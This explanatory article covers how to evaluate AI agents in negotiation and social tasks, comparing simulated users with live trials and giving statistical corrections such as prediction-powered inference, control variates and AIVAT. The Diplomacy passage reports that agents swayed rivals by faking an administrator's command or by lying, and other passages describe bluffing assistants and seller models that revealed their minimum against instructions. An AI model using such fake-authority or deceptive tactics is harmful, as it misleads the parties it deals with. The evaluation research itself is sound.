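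In a bargaining scenario, the characters reached a deal 94 percent of the time when one model wrote both parts and 30 percent when separate agents negotiated. The researchers also tested separate agents that could see each other's private information. In the friend scenario, these agents did about as well as the one model writing both parts, so shared information seems to explain most of the gap there. In the bargaining scenario, they still did much worse. A likely reason is that a separate agent can refuse a deal, while one model writing both parts controls what both sides accept.

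More deals don't necessarily mean better bargaining, because a good negotiator sometimes walks away. Training GPT-3.5 on conversations written by a single model raised its rate of deals to 93 percent, apparently by teaching it to agree, but hardly improved its ability to find shared friends.

Human raters found the single-author conversations more natural, so an evaluator can't judge how well a transcript represents real interaction by how natural it sounds. An evaluator can avoid the problem by running Ruth and the assistant separately and giving each only what that character would know. It is also worth checking whether generated conversations were produced this way before treating them as records of social behaviour.

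### Simulated bargaining partners

Simulated sellers could be easy to beat in a negotiation because of the same habits that make simulated customers easy to help. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people and older, mostly small language models bargained over a price. People usually settled near $230,000, the middle of the range that both sides could accept. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended to settle near $225,000, the seller's minimum. Several models playing the seller also revealed their minimum early, against instructions. A buyer's agent tested against such a seller might get the whole surplus, whereas a person would have given it about half.

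Simulated sellers can also be too tough. In Microsoft's bargaining test, a Gemini 3 Flash seller took nearly all the surplus from every buyer. So an evaluator can't correct for the simulation by subtracting a fixed amount from each agent's score.

Simulated partners don't necessarily behave like people, even when the overall results are similar. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) notes that in the study where GPT-4o agents earned about as much as people, partners usually accepted the agents' proposals but refused people's more often. An agent that has bargained only with models may therefore have had little practice with refusals.

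### Is a correct ranking enough?

Defenders of simulation can admit most of these errors and still argue that it is useful for comparing agents. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to know which is better, and it may not matter that both score 10 points too high. The ranking can be correct even if the scores are wrong and the agents fail for different reasons than they would with people.

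*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) measures agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. If C pairs of agents come in the same order in both rankings and D pairs come in opposite orders, then, without ties,

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means that as many pairs disagree as agree.

Tests of search engines provide some support for this defence. In *SimEval-IR* (2026), simulators that took account of whether a result was relevant ranked ten search systems much as stored relevance judgments did, with a tau of at least 0.77 in all 12 comparisons. In pooled data, how realistically simulators behaved was only modestly related to how accurately they ranked systems. *AutoSim* (2026) found a tau of 0.66 for 12 systems, so about 83 percent of pairs were in the right order, but the plausible range for tau was wide (0.30 to 0.90).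 It attributes the agreement to the model's ability to judge relevance, not to its persona. However, a searcher mostly has to recognise a good result, whereas a social partner also reacts in ways that the agent has to handle.

*SimulatorArena* is closer to social interaction. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on maths problems or documents, then rated them. The researchers used each conversation to build a profile of the person, including how they wrote and, for some simulators, what they understood or preferred. A model then played that person in a conversation with the same assistant, and a separate GPT-4o rater scored the result.

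| Task | Rank correlation with people's ratings, no profile | With the best profile |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Writing documents | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The correlation for documents rose to 0.74 with a different model as the simulator. These results are encouraging, since the simulations cost less than 3 percent as much as the human study.

However, the correlations compare 27 groups, each combining an assistant with a level of difficulty or a type of document. Some of the agreement may arise because people and simulators both give lower ratings for harder problems, which doesn't show which assistant is better. The profiles also came from the same conversations the simulators were trying to match, and an evaluator testing a new assistant might not have such conversations.

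The method may also be better at detecting bad assistants than at ranking good ones. When Dou and colleagues used it to rate 18 assistants on how well they worked with people on documents, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10, and the other, Phi-3 Medium, scored 5.57.

A simulator can make errors and still rank agents correctly if the errors help every agent about equally. Suppose a careful assistant asks for any missing details and succeeds 75 percent of the time. A hasty one never asks, so it succeeds 85 percent of the time when the user volunteers everything and 45 percent when the user doesn't. If 90 percent of simulated users volunteer everything, the hasty assistant succeeds 81 percent of the time and ranks first, but if only 40 percent of real people do, it succeeds 61 percent of the time and ranks second.

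We don't know how often this happens in customer service, because each comparison with people used only one agent and so couldn't test a ranking. The comparisons do show that simulated success rates can be far from those with real people, and that agents fail for different reasons with simulated users than with real ones. The evidence therefore supports using simulators to rank agents roughly on tasks like tutoring, writing and search, but not to predict success rates or how an agent will fail with people.

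The closest evidence on rankings for bargaining comes from the MIT tournament, where ratings by people and by AI counterparts agreed moderately. Those ratings measured how pleasant an agent was to negotiate with, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show which agent would get Ines the best price.

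## How can records and a few live trials be used together?

A few dozen live trials are usually too few to measure an agent precisely, and even ten thousand records may be badly scored or lack the situations that matter. Evaluators can combine the two by using a small sample of trusted scores to correct an easily obtained score, using known quantities to remove the effect of luck from live results, or using records to decide where a live trial should begin.

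### Correcting a cheap score with a small trusted sample

Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts of Ines's assistant at work. A model judge marks each one as a pass (1) or a fail (0), and its average is 0.80. People then mark 200 of the transcripts, chosen at random. On those 200, the judge averages 0.78 and the people average 0.66, so the judge is too generous by 0.12. The corrected estimate is

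0.80 − (0.78 − 0.66) = 0.68

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this idea, which has roots in survey sampling, into a general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The method works with any judge, however biased, as long as nobody has tuned the judge on the transcripts used to correct it. The estimate is slightly higher than the people's 0.66 because the judge rated the 200 transcripts a little lower than the full collection, which suggests they were slightly worse than usual.

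How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with people. For pass-or-fail scores, a formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the corrected estimate as

p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n

where p is the judge's pass rate, N is the number of transcripts it scored, n is the number people scored, d is the share on which they disagree, and b is the judge's average error. (The formula treats the two sets of transcripts as separate, which makes little difference here.)

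| Evidence | Estimate | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human scores alone | 0.66 | ± 0.066 |
| With a judge that disagrees on 16% of transcripts | 0.68 | ± 0.053 |
| With a judge that disagrees on 30% of transcripts | 0.68 | ± 0.074 |

Even the better judge's 10,000 scores improve the estimate only about as much as another hundred human scores would. The worse judge makes the estimate less precise than the human scores alone. To avoid this, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) gives the judge a weight λ that depends on its accuracy. In the example, the estimate becomes 0.66 + λ(0.80 − 0.78). A useless judge gets a λ near 0, which leaves the human average almost unchanged.

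The weight is an estimate, so it can be wrong when people have scored very few transcripts. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore requires at least 15 human scores. In that study's simulations, statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores found differences that didn't exist, while tests on corrected scores kept these false alarms at the intended rate.

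The basic method assumes that people score a random sample. Suppose the judge scores transcripts that contain a quarrel 0.30 too high and the rest 0.10 too high. If quarrels make up a tenth of the collection, its average error is 0.12. But if the developer sends people mostly interesting cases, and half of the 200 contain quarrels, the average error appears to be 0.20 and the corrected estimate falls to 0.60. The developer can oversample quarrels if they know by how much and weight the scores to compensate.

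The method corrects scoring errors, but it can't add situations that are missing from the transcripts. If nobody broke a promise in any of the 10,000 transcripts, people won't find a broken promise in the 200 either, so the estimate of 0.68 applies only to offices where everyone keeps their promises.

Simulated trials, like judges, can supply scores that a few live trials then correct. A developer could run 2,000 scheduling tasks with simulated colleagues, repeat a random 100 of them with real people, and use the difference to correct the simulated average. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) does something similar with agents that search for evidence to answer questions. Where rerunning every decision would be impractical, it predicts how much a decision mattered and corrects the predictions with randomly chosen reruns.

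### Removing luck from live results

Live results also depend on luck. If an evaluator generates random calendars for each scheduling episode, some sets will have many free slots in common and others hardly any. A solver that sees every calendar can calculate the best possible score for each set without a partner. Suppose the solver averages 0.70 over 100,000 sets, but 0.76 over the 50 sets the assistant got. The assistant had easier calendars than usual, so its live average of 0.65 is probably higher than it would be on typical sets.

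Statisticians call the solver's score a control variate. If v is the assistant's score in an episode, w is the solver's score on the same calendars, and ω is the solver's known average, the adjusted score is

v − c · (w − ω)

With c = 1, the assistant's average falls from 0.65 to 0.59. The adjustment is zero on average over all possible calendars, so it doesn't favour or penalise the assistant in the long run. The best value of c is the covariance of v and w divided by the variance of w. If ρ is the correlation between v and w, the share of the variance that remains is then

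1 − ρ²

A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19 percent of the variance, so about a fifth as many episodes give the same precision. A comparison that needed 144 episodes per agent would need about 27. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75 percent, so the same comparison would still need 108.

Poker researchers have taken this further because luck can make even large differences in skill hard to detect. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that needs far fewer hands to detect such a difference.

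AIVAT starts with a value function, which estimates how many chips each situation is worth to the agent. Whenever a card appears, the method averages the estimates for all the cards that could have come and subtracts the estimate for the card that did. Suppose a helpful card has a 25 percent chance of appearing and would make the agent's position worth 10 chips, while any other card would make it worth −2. The average is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1. If the helpful card comes, the correction is 1 − 10 = −9 chips, and otherwise it is 1 − (−2) = 3. These corrections average zero, and would even if the 10-chip estimate were wrong.

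AIVAT also corrects for luck in the agent's own random choices. A good player bluffs unpredictably, so some bluffs happen to come at a good moment. If the evaluator knows how often the agent bluffs in a given situation, AIVAT can correct for this luck as it does for a lucky card.

In the last step, AIVAT replaces the actual result of the hand with an average over all the private cards the agent could have held, weighted by how likely the agent was to hold them and play as it did. This works because the opponent couldn't see the agent's cards, and so would have made the same moves if the agent had held different cards and acted the same way. The estimate for the hand is this average plus the corrections.

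In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation per hand from 25.96 chips to 8.10. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needed slightly less than a tenth as many. In a much smaller game, it reduced the standard deviation by 99.8 percent when the value function was nearly perfect, and by 48 to 75 percent against an opponent that called or raised at random, because the same value function fit that opponent poorly.

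AIVAT stays unbiased only if the evaluator knows the odds of every chance event it corrects for and the strategy of any player whose choices it corrects for. The evaluator also has to fix the value function before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) deliberately broke this last rule, using 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus and human professionals. By fitting the value function to those hands, they made every player appear to win at more than 20 times what poker players consider an immense rate, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. They could also use the same hands to "prove" either that a given player had won or that he had lost. In a legitimate use, they reduced the number of hands needed by 43 percent by giving less weight to hands with uncertain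 value estimates, but this can introduce some bias.

Only part of AIVAT carries over easily to social tests. An evaluator who generates calendars or assigns secret price limits at random knows the odds and can correct for them. Correcting for the agent's own choices would require the probability of each message it might have sent and an estimate of each message's value. When no player's strategy is known, AIVAT can correct only for chance events. In the poker experiment, that correction alone reduced the number of hands needed by about a third. Correcting for lucky calendars also doesn't help a test that has too few partners.

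### Starting a live trial in the middle of a record

Suppose the log contains one conversation in which Ruth refused two slots and began to lose patience. An evaluator can restore the conversation at that point, let the new assistant write the next message, and have a responsive partner play Ruth from then on. The evaluator then doesn't have to run many whole conversations hoping that one becomes difficult.

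Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, used this approach in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven countries negotiate and then move at the same time. Their method, Critical State Analysis, reruns a single phase of a game between 30 and 120 times, which processes about one eightieth as much text as playing that many full games. In one experiment, every other country started out hostile to the one being tested, which had one round of negotiation to win them over. Pretending to issue an administrator's command worked 31 percent of the time and lying worked 11 percent, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness had little success. One small model, Mistral-Small, played all the other countries, so the results may mostly reflect its gullibility. The trials also ended after that round, too early to show whether better relations lasted.

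Restarting from a record requires a control, because language models can respond differently each time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, saved 30 games of Werewolf at the start of each day and reran the days with one player's messages reworded. When they reran the days unchanged, 14.2 percent of the other players' votes still differed from the original game, compared with about 16.3 percent when they simplified the player's language. Without the unchanged reruns, an evaluator would have attributed the full 16.3 percent to the wording. That is almost eight times the 2.1-point difference between the two sets of reruns, and even that difference could be chance.

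In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) restarted games of Mafia, which is similar to Werewolf, at 11 recorded votes. At each vote, they tried 20 versions of the voter's message, including the original, and continued the game once from each version. At one of these votes, the villagers lost after the original message but won after three of the others. But we would also expect three wins in 20 if the villagers had a 15 percent chance of winning whatever the voter said. Karpov and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a message's effect requires repeated controls.

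An evaluator also has to choose which moments to restart. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) trained a program to predict which recorded events would have a large effect if changed. On unfamiliar kinds of records, its top five choices included 93 percent of the events that a reference method had marked as important, but the program doesn't yet account for agents that respond differently on each run. Choosing eventful moments helps an evaluator find weaknesses efficiently, as it did for the judge that provoked conflicts in the simulated family, but the average result won't represent ordinary work. If the evaluator picks moments at random with known probabilities, weights like those in importance sampling can recover the average for ordinary work.

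Records can also be used to build a simulated user who responds to the agent. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) did this in *SWE-WhatIf* with 89 recorded sessions in which people worked with coding agents. For each session, a language model listed what the person wanted, what they would accept, and what had prompted each request. A simulated user then wrote new replies based on this list instead of replaying the person's old messages. An earlier method kept the recorded messages but chose when to send them. In 96 percent of its runs, it let the agent continue at a point where the real person had stepped in, compared with 6 percent of runs with the new method.

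The new simulated user is still based only on what the recording contains. It doesn't react to habits the original agent didn't have, however irritating, and it treats everything the person didn't object to as satisfactory. In 52 percent of runs, it also asked for work the real person had never requested.

### What a restart assumes about partners' beliefs

A restored conversation contains everything Ruth read and wrote, but not what she concluded from it. Such conclusions matter in games with hidden information, where the history of actions and observations isn't enough to determine what a situation is worth. As Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, its value also depends on the players' policies and on what they believe about each other's private information.

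Suppose Ines's assistant offers 70 euros for the bicycle and calls this its final offer. The seller would accept as little as 60, so agreeing gives her a surplus of 10. If the seller refuses, an honest assistant walks away and she gets nothing, while a bluffing one raises its offer to 80 and she gets a surplus of 20. She should accept unless she thinks the chance of a bluff is above 50 percent.

The old assistant bluffed 10 percent of the time, and the seller knows this from earlier sales. The new one bluffs 60 percent of the time. In a trial restarted from the old record, the seller still trusts the assistant and accepts, so Ines gets a surplus of 30 euros. Once sellers learn how the new assistant behaves, they will refuse. Ines will then get 20 euros when the assistant was bluffing and nothing when it wasn't, an average of 12 euros. The restarted trial therefore overrates the new assistant,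 because the seller's trust is based on how the old one behaved.

If the partner is an AI agent, an evaluator can save its private notes and instructions along with the conversation, but the partner's beliefs can still vary. When Karpov and colleagues asked agents the same private questions five times at each of nine saved moments, 46.7 percent of the pairs of answers disagreed. Some of this disagreement may come from how agents report their beliefs, but it is still a good reason to run several continuations from each saved moment.

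Nobody can restore a person to an earlier state of mind. Another person can read the transcript and take over, but won't feel the first person's irritation at being offered two unsuitable slots. An evaluator can test how much a partner's attitude affects the results by telling some partners that the assistant is trustworthy and others that it often bluffs. If the new assistant does better than the old one only with trusting partners, its advantage may disappear as its reputation spreads.

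### Checking that an offline score predicts live results

To justify using an offline score alone for routine comparisons, a developer needs to test it on held-out agents, which played no part in its design. The developer fixes the criteria and their weights, then evaluates these agents offline and live. The agents should come from several developers and training methods, since ten versions of one model are much weaker evidence than ten unrelated agents. The variety of methods matters because in Hanabi, prediction scores were a poor guide to which method would play best.

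The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is a rank correlation, which is very uncertain when there are few agents. Kim and colleagues used their simulated users to rank five models and compared the result with a ranking from real people's sessions with coding agents. Kendall's tau was 0.80, compared with 0.60 for an earlier simulation and 0.53 for a test without users. Five models make only ten pairs, so 0.80 means that nine were in the same order and 0.60 means that eight were. A random ranking would reach 0.80 or more about 4 percent of the time. The result is encouraging, but the new simulation matched the real ranking on only one more pair than the earlier one did.

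Duffy and colleagues compared twelve models' Diplomacy results with their scores from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between chatbots' answers. Their published figures give a rank correlation of 0.62, but with only twelve models, the 95 percent range runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. With 50 unrelated models, it would narrow to about 0.4 to 0.8. The same three models led both lists in the same order, but Llama 3.3 70B, last of the twelve in Chatbot Arena, came sixth in Diplomacy.

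An overall correlation can also hide differences between kinds of interaction. In the coding study, GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five on tasks where none of the user's requests depended on what happened during the session, but fourth on tasks where some did. A developer should therefore check the offline score separately for the situations the agent will face, and among the agents that are serious candidates.

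A score that predicts well today may stop doing so when the models change. If current agents give in too quickly when they bargain, an offline score that rewards refusing the first offer will identify the better negotiators. But the same score will favour agents that lose deals if the next generation is stubborn. The developer can detect this by running a new random set of live episodes after each major change to the agents or their partners. A correction for a model judge can also become outdated. The 0.12 subtracted from the judge's average was measured on one assistant's transcripts, and the judge might overrate a new assistant with a more polished style more often, so people would have to score a fresh sample.
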